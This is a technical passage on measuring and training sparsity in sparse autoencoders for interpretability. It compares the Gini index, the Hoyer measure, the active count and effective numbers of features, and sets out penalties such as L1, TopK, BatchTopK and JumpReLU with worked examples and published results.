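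### Rescaling a feature

The scaling criterion is better justified. The units of a feature's activation are arbitrary, and multiplying the whole code by ten doesn't change which features matter relative to the others. The drawback, which *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges for its own Gini index, is that a list of uniformly weak responses gets the same score as a list of uniformly strong ones. That paper therefore reports the size of the responses alongside the index.

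However, the criterion is too weak for SAEs because it covers only the case where all activations change together. If one feature's activation becomes ten times larger on every token and its direction becomes ten times shorter, the feature still fires on the same tokens and adds the same vector to the reconstruction.

Rescaling the first feature of the code [4, 4, 0, 0] in this way gives [40, 4, 0, 0]. The active count stays at 2. The Gini index rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and the Hoyer measure from 0.59 to 0.91, although the explanation has not changed.

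Giving every direction the same length solves this problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes an SAE with directions normalized in this way as standard. For an SAE without that constraint, multiplying each activation by the length of its direction before computing the score has the same effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers who compare SAEs to record how they normalized the decoder, because the choice changes the scale of the activations. The scaling criterion should therefore cover rescaling each feature separately, provided that its direction changes to compensate. The active count meets this stronger criterion without any normalization, an advantage that the six criteria don't capture.

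When feature vectors have equal lengths, their activations can be compared to see which features contribute more to the reconstruction. But a feature that contributes a lot may still have little effect on later layers. All measures based on activation strength have this weakness.

### Does a dominant feature help?

The Robin Hood and Bill Gates criteria both favor codes in which one feature is much stronger than the rest. Whether this helps a reader depends on how much of the code they intend to read.

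The activations [9, 1] and [5, 5] both have two active features, but the first is more concentrated. If the two features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, a reader who looks only at the strongest feature misses 1/82 of the squared length of the first reconstruction and half that of the second. Concentration therefore helps a reader who only has time for one feature. It doesn't help a reader who looks at both, because "strongly a city, slightly France" is no easier to understand than "equally a city and France".

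A dominant feature also helps only if it is clear, and there is evidence that dominant features are slightly less clear than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. They sampled features from more than 600 SAEs and had a language model write a short description of each. A language model then used only the description to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they activated the feature. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The dominant features scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs.

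The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. But it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing frequencies, so the fact that dominant features fire more often doesn't fully explain it. They also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data built from 128 known concepts, which required no judgments from a language model. In 71 of these SAEs, the dominant features matched a single concept significantly less cleanly than the others did.

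These results weaken strict Robin Hood's assumption that shifting activation towards the strongest feature is always an improvement, because the shift puts more of the explanation on features that language models describe slightly less well. They don't show that a concentrated code is harder to read than an even one, because they compare features within an SAE. Training for a lower count seems to shift activation towards the strongest feature. Zhang and Wang found that, among SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, sparser ones had more dominant top features in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary width.

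A weaker form of the Robin Hood criterion is easier to defend. It requires only that moving activation from a stronger feature to a weaker one never makes the code score as *sparser*, so the score may stay the same. The active count meets this requirement because the stronger feature must remain larger than the weaker one after the transfer, which means a transfer can switch a feature on but never off. Kurtosis still fails this version.

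The case for the Bill Gates criterion is weaker. Once a feature holds 99% of the activation, the reader learns nothing more if it gets stronger. The criterion also rewards strengthening features that are active almost everywhere. Zhang and Wang found that the ten features that fire most often held a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. A reader learns little about any one token from a feature that is strong on half of all tokens, but under this criterion, strengthening that feature enough would make the codes for all those tokens count as sparser. A measure may meet Bill Gates as a side effect of other properties, but there is no reason to require it.

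### A faint background on every feature

Rising Tide requires sparsity to fall when every feature's activation increases by the same amount. The direction is reasonable, since a uniform background adds clutter for a reader without adding information. It is harder to say how far the score should fall.

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active on a token, each with a strength of 1. Suppose we then add 0.001 to every feature's activation.

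| Measure | Before | After adding 0.001 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Active count | 64 | 16,384 |
| Gini | 0.996 | 0.793 |
| Hoyer | 0.945 | 0.929 |

The number of active features rises from 64 to the maximum, although the original 64 are still a thousand times stronger than the newly active ones. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard call L0 completely inappropriate in the presence of noise.

Most activations in real SAEs are exactly zero, so a long tail of faint activations is more realistic than a background on every feature. Zhang and Wang handle this tail by ignoring activations below a tiny threshold and by counting how many features, starting from the strongest, it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation. For the code [10, 1, 1, 1], the counts are 1 and 4. These counts are easy to understand, but they still change in whole steps, so a tiny change in strength can add a feature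 to the count.

A reader needs a measure that changes only slightly when the code changes slightly. The Gini index and the Hoyer measure meet this requirement, but the active count does not. The requirement differs from Rising Tide, which concerns only the direction of the change.

Some statisticians think that even the Hoyer measure gives small entries too much weight. In *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) study factor analysis, which explains many observed variables through a few hidden factors. Analysts interpret a factor by its loadings, which describe how strongly each variable is tied to it, and they prefer factors with a few large loadings and the rest near zero. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues say that most statisticians consider a list with 95% of its mass in one entry ideal,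 but that its Hoyer measure is only about 0.7.

That figure depends on what "mass" means. Suppose there are ten entries and the nine smallest are equal. If the largest entry holds 95% of the sum of squares, the Hoyer measure is 0.70, as they report. If it holds 95% of the plain sum, the measure is 0.98. The complaint is therefore fair only if "mass" means the sum of squares, but in that case the nine small entries together make up about 40% of the plain sum and are not really negligible.

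Their replacement keeps Hoyer's formula but uses L2 and L4 (the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers) in place of L1 and L2. It gives 0.97 for the list that scored 0.70. For lists of a fixed length, the new measure rises exactly when L4/L2 does, and L4/L2 is the fourth root of kurtosis, so it ranks lists just as kurtosis does. Because it suppresses small entries so strongly, it can rise after a transfer from a stronger entry to a weaker one. Unlike the Hoyer measure, it therefore fails even the weak form of Robin Hood.

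The complaint about the Hoyer measure hardly applies to SAE codes. A code with 64 active features out of 16,384, the strongest of which accounts for 95% of the sum of squares, has a Hoyer measure of 0.99. But almost any code from such an SAE would score high.

### Why the Gini index is always near 1

The Gini index equals the share of inactive features when the active ones are equally strong, and nearly all of an SAE's features are inactive. The equality follows from the weights in the Gini formula. If *n* of *N* features are active, the weights for the active features run from (n − ½)/N down to ½/N, so their average is n/2N. Doubling this and subtracting it from 1 gives

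Gini = 1 − n/N = 1 − active count / dictionary width

With 64 equally strong active features out of 16,384, the index is 0.996. Unequal strengths can only raise it, and its maximum is 1 − 1/N, where N is the total number of features. Every code with 64 or fewer active features therefore has an index between 0.9961 and 0.9999. Halving the number of equally strong features from 64 to 32 raises the index by only 0.002.

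Extra decimal places would solve this if every SAE had the same width. They don't help when widths differ, because width can affect the Gini index more than the number of active features the reader sees does. An SAE with 128 equally active features out of 65,536 has a Gini index of 0.998. By this measure it is sparser than the SAE with 64 out of 16,384, although its explanations are twice as long.

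The Gini index fails both of the revised requirements, but multiplying 1 − Gini by the width N gives a measure that meets them. This product is a number of features rather than a degree of inequality. It equals the active count when the active features are equally strong and is smaller when they are not. Adding inactive features doesn't change it, because 1 − Gini shrinks by the same factor by which the width grows. Cloning the features doubles it, because the width doubles while the Gini index stays the same.

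### Effective numbers of features

Ecologists have a family of measures of this kind. A forest may contain fifty species of tree, but if nearly all the trees are beeches, fifty is a misleading description of its diversity. An effective number of species is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. The standard measures are the Hill numbers, named after Mark Hill, who published an article on them in 1973.

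To apply them to a code, let pᵢ be the share of the total activation that feature *i* holds. The effective number of features of order *q* is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum covers the active features only. At order 0, every active feature contributes 1 to the sum, so D₀ is the active count. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). At order 2 it is 1/Σ pᵢ², which equals (L1/L2)². Higher orders give less weight to weak features.

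The code [10, 1, 1, 1] has four active features, but one of them holds 10/13 of the activation. Its effective number is 4 at order 0, 2.21 at order 1 and 1.64 at order 2. The table shows how these numbers respond to the changes that the six criteria describe.

| Code | Active count (order 0) | Order 1 | Order 2 | N × (1 − Gini) | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 1, 1, 1] | 4 | 2.21 | 1.64 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
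| Ten times stronger throughout | 4 | 2.21 | 1.64 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Four inactive features added | 4 | 2.21 | 1.64 | 1.92 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Every feature cloned | 8 | 4.42 | 3.28 | 3.85 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 2 moved from the strongest to another: [8, 3, 1, 1] | 4 | 2.81 | 2.25 | 2.23 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Strongest raised to 20 | 4 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 added to every feature | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

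Effective numbers fall as a code gets sparser, while the Gini index and the Hoyer measure rise. The Hoyer measure changes under cloning here only because the code is so short.

Cloning doubles the measure for every order q. It halves each share and doubles the number of terms, which multiplies the sum by 2 × (½)^q = 2^(1 − q). Raising that factor to the power 1/(1 − q) gives 2.

Effective numbers are also less sensitive to faint activations. When all 16,384 features gain 0.001, as in the earlier example, the effective number rises from 64 to 327 at order 1 and to 101 at order 2. N × (1 − Gini) rises to about 3,390, which suggests it is a poor choice where long tails are common.

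Recent work on SAEs uses these formulas, but mostly to count other things. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for four language models, uses the order-2 number to measure how many of the models use a feature. The number is 4 if all four use it equally often and 1 if only one does.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, apply the order-1 number to SAE activations. To estimate how many features a network layer represents, they add up each feature's activation over the whole text sample before calculating the shares. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 SAE features were active somewhere in the sample, but the effective number was 5,600.

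Pooling the tokens in this way does not measure how many features a reader has to consider at once. The invented SAE from the first table in this reference has five features, which describe "Paris", "Lima", "March", "Friday" and "def". Its effective number at order 1 is 4.1 if all five tokens are pooled, but 1.4 if it is computed for each token and then averaged. The pooled number is large because different tokens use different features, as one would hope in a good dictionary.

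Bereska and colleagues also advise against taking their pooled numbers as literal counts. In a small network trained on a logical task, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak. They attribute the growth to single features splitting into finer ones. They recommend comparing only networks analysed with the same SAE settings, which is sensible for the per-token version too.

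The order-1 number is calculated from entropy, which has the further advantage of adding across independent parts, but this matters more for measuring how many bits an explanation takes than for reading it. Zhang and Wang count the features needed to account for 75% or 95% of the activation. Of the published measures, theirs is closest in purpose to a per-token effective number.

### What strengths alone cannot show

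Sparsity measures have a more serious problem that changing the criteria or the formula doesn't fix. They depend only on the strengths of a code's entries, not on their order, so they don't measure which features are active, and that is the information a reader needs from the code.

Suppose an SAE has perfectly clear features, and we arrange its codes for a large sample of text with one row per token. If we shuffle the entries of each row separately, every row still contains the same activation strengths, so its active count, Gini index, Hoyer measure and effective numbers are unchanged, as are their averages over the sample. But each column now holds activations from an arbitrary collection of tokens, and no feature means anything. Any measure that ignores the order of entries within a row must therefore give the clear codes and the shuffled ones the same score. The earlier example, where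 "Lima" and "Friday" swapped features in the invented SAE, was a small case of this.

No SAE would produce the shuffled codes, because its decoder has one fixed direction per feature and the reconstruction would be terrible. This constraint explains why sparsity can be useful in training even though it can't measure clarity. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that if inputs tend to contain one concept at a time, a dictionary whose directions match the concepts needs only one active feature per input. Turning the directions away from the concepts forces the SAE to combine several features, so most such rotations make the codes less sparse.

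For instance, suppose two concepts never occur together, have directions at right angles, and each have a strength of 5 when present. A dictionary whose directions match the concepts gives the codes [5, 0] and [0, 5]. Rotating both dictionary directions by 45 degrees changes the first code to [3.54, 3.54] and raises its active count from 1 to 2, so a preference for sparse codes picks the correct dictionary.

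This argument depends on how the concepts occur in the data and on comparing dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well. Even perfect reconstruction is not enough in general. The dictionary of unlimited size in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* only catalogues the data, yet it reconstructs the data perfectly with an effective number of 1 at every order.

Less extreme failures occur in real SAEs. Zhang and Wang examined two features from an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Identical directions would score 1, and Zhang and Wang treat features that score 0.7 or higher as redundant. In a sample of text, the first feature fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they fired together on only 7. Zhang and Wang then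 added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both directions tended to make the same target word more likely. The first did so in 15 of the 18 prompts, and the second in 16.

The SAE seems to have divided one direction between two features according to context, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call sharding. The two features almost never fire together, so a typical code contains only one of them, and its active count and effective number are the same as with a single undivided feature. Zhang and Wang found that in about a fifth of feature pairs with similar directions, the two features fire in largely separate places.

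Measuring how concentrated each feature's associations are, instead of how few features are active on each input, doesn't solve the problem. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores how strongly each feature is associated with each word in the model's vocabulary, then computes the entropy and Gini index of those scores. It treats low entropy as suggesting that the feature has a clear meaning. But a feature tied equally to "Paris" and "Lima" has the same entropy as one tied equally to "Paris" and "Friday". Telling them apart requires information about what the words mean, or a test of whether a description of the feature predicts its activations.

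### A revised list of criteria

The list below is our own proposal, based on the arguments above, though several entries adapt criteria that Hurley and Rickard use. "Yes*" means the measure passes if all decoder directions have the same length.

| A measure of how readable a code is should … | In place of | Active count | Gini and Hoyer | Effective number, order 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay the same when the dictionary gains an inactive feature | Babies | yes | no | yes |
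| double when every feature has a copy | Cloning | yes | no | yes |
| stay the same when a feature's activation grows and its direction shrinks to match | Scaling | yes | yes* | yes* |
| never count a code as sparser after a transfer from a stronger feature to a weaker one | Robin Hood | yes | yes | yes |
| change only slightly when activations change slightly | Rising Tide | no | yes | yes |
| equal *n* for *n* equally strong features | (new) | yes | no | yes |
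| depend on what the features respond to | (new) | no | no | no |

Nothing in this list replaces the Bill Gates criterion. The list needs no separate entry for the direction of change in Rising Tide, because adding a constant to every activation and then rescaling is equivalent to a series of transfers from stronger features to weaker ones.

The active count does much better on this list than on the original one, where it passed only Scaling. Apart from the last requirement, which no measure of strengths can meet, it fails only on small changes in activation. That failure matters a great deal for an SAE with many weakly active features, but little for one whose active features are all reasonably strong. Comparing the active count with the effective number on the same codes would distinguish the two cases. For example, if the count is 64, an order-1 number of 50 means the count is a fair description,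 while an order-1 number of 8 means most of the active features contribute very little.

The requirements don't determine which order to use, and the choice can reverse a ranking. The codes [0, 5, 5, 5] and [2, 2, 2, 9], whose Lorenz curves cross, have effective numbers of 3 and 4 at order 0 (the count of active features), 3.00 and 3.04 at order 1, and 3.00 and 2.42 at order 2. A low order suits a reader who intends to examine every active feature, and a high order suits one who will stop after the strongest few. Until there is evidence about how people read codes, reporting orders 0, 1 and 2 together is safer than picking one.

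## Choosing a training objective: the count and its substitutes

The sparsity term λS(f) in an SAE's loss should be a function that training can lower in small steps. The active count changes only by whole numbers, so researchers either replace it with another function or control it indirectly. This choice affects how strong the features are, how many of them die and how clear they are, even when two SAEs have the same count.

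### Why the count has no useful gradient

Training lowers the loss by following its slope. Weakening a feature's activation from 0.5 to 0.4, or even to 0.01, leaves the count of active features unchanged. The count drops by 1 only when the activation reaches zero. The count's slope is therefore zero at every positive activation, so it gives training no slope to follow toward weaker activations.

Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 50 features from 80,000. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, classifies the exact problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

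A case with one feature shows what minimizing the count would do if it were possible. Suppose the feature's direction has length 1 and the input contains the feature with strength x. Leaving the feature off gives a squared error of x². Switching it on adds λ to the loss whatever its activation, so the best activation is f = x, which removes the error. The ideal SAE would therefore switch the feature on only when x is greater than √λ, and would then set its activation to x.

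### How L1 shrinks activations

The oldest substitute in SAE work is L1, the sum of the activations:

S(f) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ

Its slope is 1 for every active feature, so training always has a reason to weaken it. With one feature, the loss is (x − f)² + λf. The slope of this loss with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = x − λ/2

If x is less than λ/2, the best activation is zero. The table compares the two penalties for λ = 1.

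| True strength x | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best activation with the count as penalty | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best activation with L1 as penalty | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

L1 subtracts λ/2 from every active feature's activation, however strong it is. This is called shrinkage, and it arises because λ determines both which activations are removed and how much the rest are reduced. Removing activations of up to 0.4 requires a λ of 0.8, which also subtracts 0.4 from every activation that survives.

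*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. It kept each SAE's directions and choice of active features fixed, and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with L1, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's. TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, showed no such bias. Using the optimized activations closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so shrinkage isn't the only drawback of L1.

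Training can also lower the L1 penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. The usual remedy, as in the previous section, is to give every direction the same length. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative, which is to multiply each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

Neither remedy makes L1 sensitive to how concentrated a code is. The codes [2, 0, 0, 0] and [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5] both have an L1 of 2, although the first has one active feature and the second has four. L1 still produces sparse codes because the code also has to reconstruct the input. In the earlier example of two concepts at right angles, L1 is 5 for the correct dictionary and 7.07 for the rotated one, so it favours the correct one. But if four features share a single direction of length 1, these two codes give the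 same reconstruction as well as the same penalty, so training doesn't favour one active feature over four redundant ones.

### Penalties that press harder on weak features

Raising each activation to a power p between 0 and 1 before adding up brings the penalty closer to the count:

S(f) = f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … + fₘᵖ

As p approaches 0, every active feature adds close to 1 to the penalty. With p = ½, the penalty is 1.41 for [2, 0, 0, 0] and 2.83 for [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5], so it favours the concentrated code. Its slope is 5 at an activation of 0.01 but only 0.25 at an activation of 4, so it pushes weak features towards zero much harder than strong ones. In the one-feature case with λ = 1, a true strength of 5 shrinks to 4.89, compared with 4.5 when p = 1.

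However, training can get stuck, because the penalty's slope grows without limit near zero and a feature that is weak early in training may disappear before it becomes useful. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) therefore introduced p-annealing, which starts with L1 and gradually lowers p during training, adjusting λ so that the penalty's strength does not jump. The paper tested the method on models trained on board games, where researchers can check an SAE's features against the known state of the board.

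Annealing does not prevent features from dying. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on the language model Pythia-160M. Only about 73% of the features stayed alive with p-annealing alone, compared with about 80% with ordinary L1 training. Adding a constraint to p-annealing that ties each feature's encoder weights to its direction kept almost all of them alive.

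The hyperbolic tangent gives another approximation to the count:

S(f) = tanh(f₁) + tanh(f₂) + … + tanh(fₘ)

The tanh penalty rises with a slope of 1 near zero and levels off at a value of 1. Its slope is about 0.07 at an activation of 2 and about 0.0002 at 5, so it hardly shrinks strong features. But this also leaves training with almost no gradient for switching a strong feature off, so the penalty does very little to make a feature that is strong on half of all tokens fire less often.

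*DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019), a paper on removing unneeded weights from neural networks, discusses a similar function, (1 + ε)f/(ε + f). For a large ε it behaves like L1, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the count. (The paper reverses the second limit, stating that the function approaches the count as the parameter grows.) Both functions depend on the units of activation, because whether an activation of 2 is strong depends on the scale at which the function levels off. They therefore fail Scaling and have the same loophole as L1 unless the directions have a fixed length.

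### Fixing the count with TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty. Let zⱼ = wⱼ · (a − b) + cⱼ be a feature's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before it applies ReLU. The SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. The count is k, or lower if fewer than k pre-activations are positive, so researchers don't have to search for the λ that produces the count they want.

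TopK avoids L1 shrinkage because it doesn't penalize the strength of the selected features. It may also make features easier to describe at the same count. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used an automatic method to describe each feature by short patterns of words. The descriptions of TopK features covered a share of the features' activations more than 1.5 times as large as the descriptions of features from L1 SAEs of the same width and similar count did, with only slightly lower precision.

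TopK's best-known side effect is dead features. A feature outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. If this happens on every token, the feature never changes again. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. Two changes reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features. The encoder weights began as copies of the features' directions, and an extra loss term trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

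TopK also gives every token the same number of features, however much information its activations contain. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, sets the limit for a whole batch instead. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest pre-activations, whichever tokens they belong to. Suppose a batch contains two tokens, k is 2, and the pre-activations are as follows.

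| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 6 |
| Second token | 3, 2, 1, 0.5 | 3, 2 | 3 |

TopK keeps a fixed number of active features per token, so it can discard an activation of 6 from one token while keeping an activation of 2 from another. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference between fixing the count per token and fixing it per batch through the multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty on each active feature. A fixed count per token implies a different λ for every token, while a fixed count per batch implies one λ for all tokens in the batch.

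Bussmann and colleagues found that the count in a BatchTopK SAE ranged from 1 on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The lowest counts came mostly from the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information. At the same average count, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK did in both GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma 2 2B. The researchers did not have people judge the features, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK features because the designs are similar.

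BatchTopK makes a token's code depend on which other tokens are in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, the SAE switches to a single threshold for all features, estimated from the smallest activations that BatchTopK kept in a series of batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this switch as part of the standard method.

BatchTopK also tends to give more features to tokens with larger pre-activations, which is a subtler weakness. If the second token's pre-activations in the table were all four times larger, the four largest values in the batch would be 12, 9, 8 and 7. Each token would get two features, although the second token's pre-activations would have the same proportions as before. Enforcing the count with BatchTopK therefore doesn't meet Scaling unless the inputs have comparable sizes, even though the count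 itself does.

### Learning a threshold for each feature

JumpReLU SAEs put the count itself into the loss and give every feature its own threshold θⱼ:

fⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ > θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU's threshold determines whether a feature is active without changing how strong it is when active. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 5 when its concept is present and 0.4 when the concept is absent. An SAE with an ordinary ReLU can remove the false activation only by lowering the feature's offset by 0.4, which reduces the true activation to 4.6. With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU removes the false activation and keeps the true one at 5.

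Learning the thresholds brings back the missing gradient. On any one token, a tiny change in θⱼ almost never switches the feature on or off. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the average loss over all tokens does change smoothly. If a feature's pre-activation is between 1.00 and 1.01 on 10 tokens out of 1,000, raising the threshold from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the average count by 0.01. In general,

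slope of the average loss = (Iⱼ − λ) × pⱼ(θⱼ)

where pⱼ(θⱼ) is the density of the feature's pre-activations at the threshold, and Iⱼ is the amount by which an activation there reduces the reconstruction error. If Iⱼ is less than λ, activations near the threshold aren't worth their cost, and training raises the threshold. It settles where the two are equal. In the one-feature case this happens at θ = √λ, the same cutoff as for minimizing the count directly.

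Training estimates this slope from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. It replaces the slope of the step, which is zero almost everywhere, with a small bump over that window. This technique is called a straight-through estimator. The gradient from the count affects only the thresholds, so the weights learn only from the reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE.

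Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the language model Gemma 2 9B. At the same average number of active features, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs also separate whether a feature is active from how strong it is, but they train with an L1 penalty. Five raters found features from the three designs about equally interpretable.

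The known side effect is that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and such features tend to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, but the average count is the sum of all the features' firing frequencies, so even 50 of them would add at least 5 to an average that was below 100. One plausible reason for the extra features is that the count treats every activation the same regardless of strength, which favors features that are strong on many tokens, whereas L1 penalizes strong activations more.

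Bussmann and colleagues object that a JumpReLU SAE can't be set to a chosen count and that finding the right λ by trial and error takes a lot of compute. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already proposed replacing the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)², which pushes the count towards the target from either side.

### The ratio of L1 to L2

Dividing L1 by L2 gives a penalty that doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations:

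S(f) = (f₁ + … + fₘ) / √(f₁² + … + fₘ²)

This is the ratio inside the Hoyer measure, and its square is the effective number of features of order 2.

In *DeepHoyer*, Yang and colleagues show how minimizing the squared ratio changes a list of weights, and the same result applies to activations. Entries smaller than the sum of squares divided by the sum shrink towards zero, and larger entries grow. For the code [1, 3, 5], this threshold is 35/9, or about 3.9, so the penalty weakens the features at 1 and 3 and strengthens the one at 5. The ratio avoids L1's uniform shrinkage, but it still distorts the activations by exaggerating the strongest features, and only the reconstruction error limits their growth.

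The next table compares the penalties on four codes. The second code spreads the first over four features, the third doubles the first, and the fourth adds a weak second feature. The last column lists the criteria each penalty meets among codes of a fixed length.

| Penalty (lower means sparser) | [2, 0, 0, 0] | [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5] | [4, 0, 0, 0] | [1.9, 0.1, 0, 0] | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
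| Active count | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Scaling |
| L1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Rising Tide |
| Sum of square roots (p = ½) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2 | 1.69 | Robin Hood, Rising Tide |
| tanh | 0.96 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 1.06 | Robin Hood, Rising Tide |
| L1/L2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.05 | Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide, Bill Gates |

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all control the count, so the first row of the table applies to the quantity they limit. The ratio should be the best penalty in the table by the original criteria.

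### Clearer features at the same count

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) directly tested whether adding a sparsity penalty helps when the count is already fixed. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on three image models. CLIP and SigLIP2 had learned from images paired with text, and a vision transformer (ViT) had learned from labelled images. For each model they used two image datasets, ImageNet and Open Images, and set k to 32, 64 or 128. They trained every version three times from different random starting points.

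The two penalties act on the activations after ReLU but before the SAE selects the top k. The first, off-support L1, adds up the activations that the selection discards. The second is the L1/L2 ratio of all the activations. Both skip any feature that isn't selected for at least one image in the current batch, because the penalty would push that feature towards zero with nothing to counter it. Without this exemption, off-support L1 killed 2,514 features instead of 40 in a CLIP SAE trained on Open Images with k = 32.

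To measure how monosemantic a feature is, Jacquier and colleagues compared the images that activate it. An image model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar embeddings for images it treats as similar. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of images, with more weight on pairs that activate the feature strongly. For each penalty, the researchers chose the λ that gave the highest score on separate validation images without making the reconstruction worse than the plain SAE's.

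Each cell below gives the mean score for plain TopK, then with off-support L1, then with the ratio.

| Model and images | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 / 0.526 / 0.503 | 0.464 / 0.505 / 0.483 | 0.424 / 0.444 / 0.432 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 / 0.445 / 0.425 | 0.386 / 0.424 / 0.401 | 0.360 / 0.393 / 0.368 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 / 0.594 / 0.586 | 0.576 / 0.591 / 0.575 | 0.560 / 0.580 / 0.561 |
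| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 / 0.546 / 0.538 | 0.519 / 0.545 / 0.522 | 0.500 / 0.528 / 0.503 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 / 0.474 / 0.414 | 0.239 / 0.309 / 0.289 | 0.155 / 0.193 / 0.164 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 / 0.290 / 0.265 | 0.129 / 0.217 / 0.195 | 0.091 / 0.151 / 0.120 |

Off-support L1 has the highest score in all 18 cases. The largest gain is for the ViT on ImageNet with k = 32, where the score rises from 0.346 to 0.474. Reconstruction is almost the same: the SAE accounts for 78.0% of the variance in the embeddings instead of 77.6%. Standard deviations across repeated runs were at most 0.003, so chance can't explain gains of this size.

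Among the plain SAEs, scores fall as k rises in every row, which gives the count some support. But the count is a poor guide for comparing SAEs trained with different objectives. In five of the six rows, an SAE with off-support L1 and k = 64 scores higher than a plain SAE with k = 32, so choosing the one with fewer active features would mean choosing the less monosemantic features.

Penalizing activations that the SAE discards can still matter, because a feature discarded on one image may be selected on another. In a plain TopK SAE, a feature can respond faintly to many kinds of images without affecting the loss, as long as it stays outside the top k. On an image where few other features respond, a faint response may be enough to enter the top k. Off-support L1 trains the encoder to suppress such responses. The average strengths of the selected activations hardly changed in the case that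 Jacquier and colleagues plotted, so a hidden drop in the count probably doesn't explain the gain. The weakest activations also became more coherent. In plain SAEs, the images that barely activated a feature often had little to do with those that activated it most, whereas with off-support L1 the main concept tended to persist across the whole range of activation strengths.

The ratio meets more criteria than L1, but it brought the smaller gain in every case and no gain for SigLIP2 on ImageNet with k = 32 or 64. It did concentrate more of the activation in the strongest few features, which is what its formula rewards, and SAEs trained with it lost less accuracy when Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer than k features. It also gave the best reconstruction in all 18 cases. Concentrating the code therefore seems to be different from making its features clearer.

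Off-support L1 and the ratio differ in more than their formulas, because the ratio acts on the selected features and off-support L1 does not. When Jacquier and colleagues extended L1 to the selected features for Open Images with k = 64, reconstruction deteriorated much faster as λ rose, and the best monosemanticity score was lower. Which features a penalty acts on may therefore matter more than how many criteria its formula meets.

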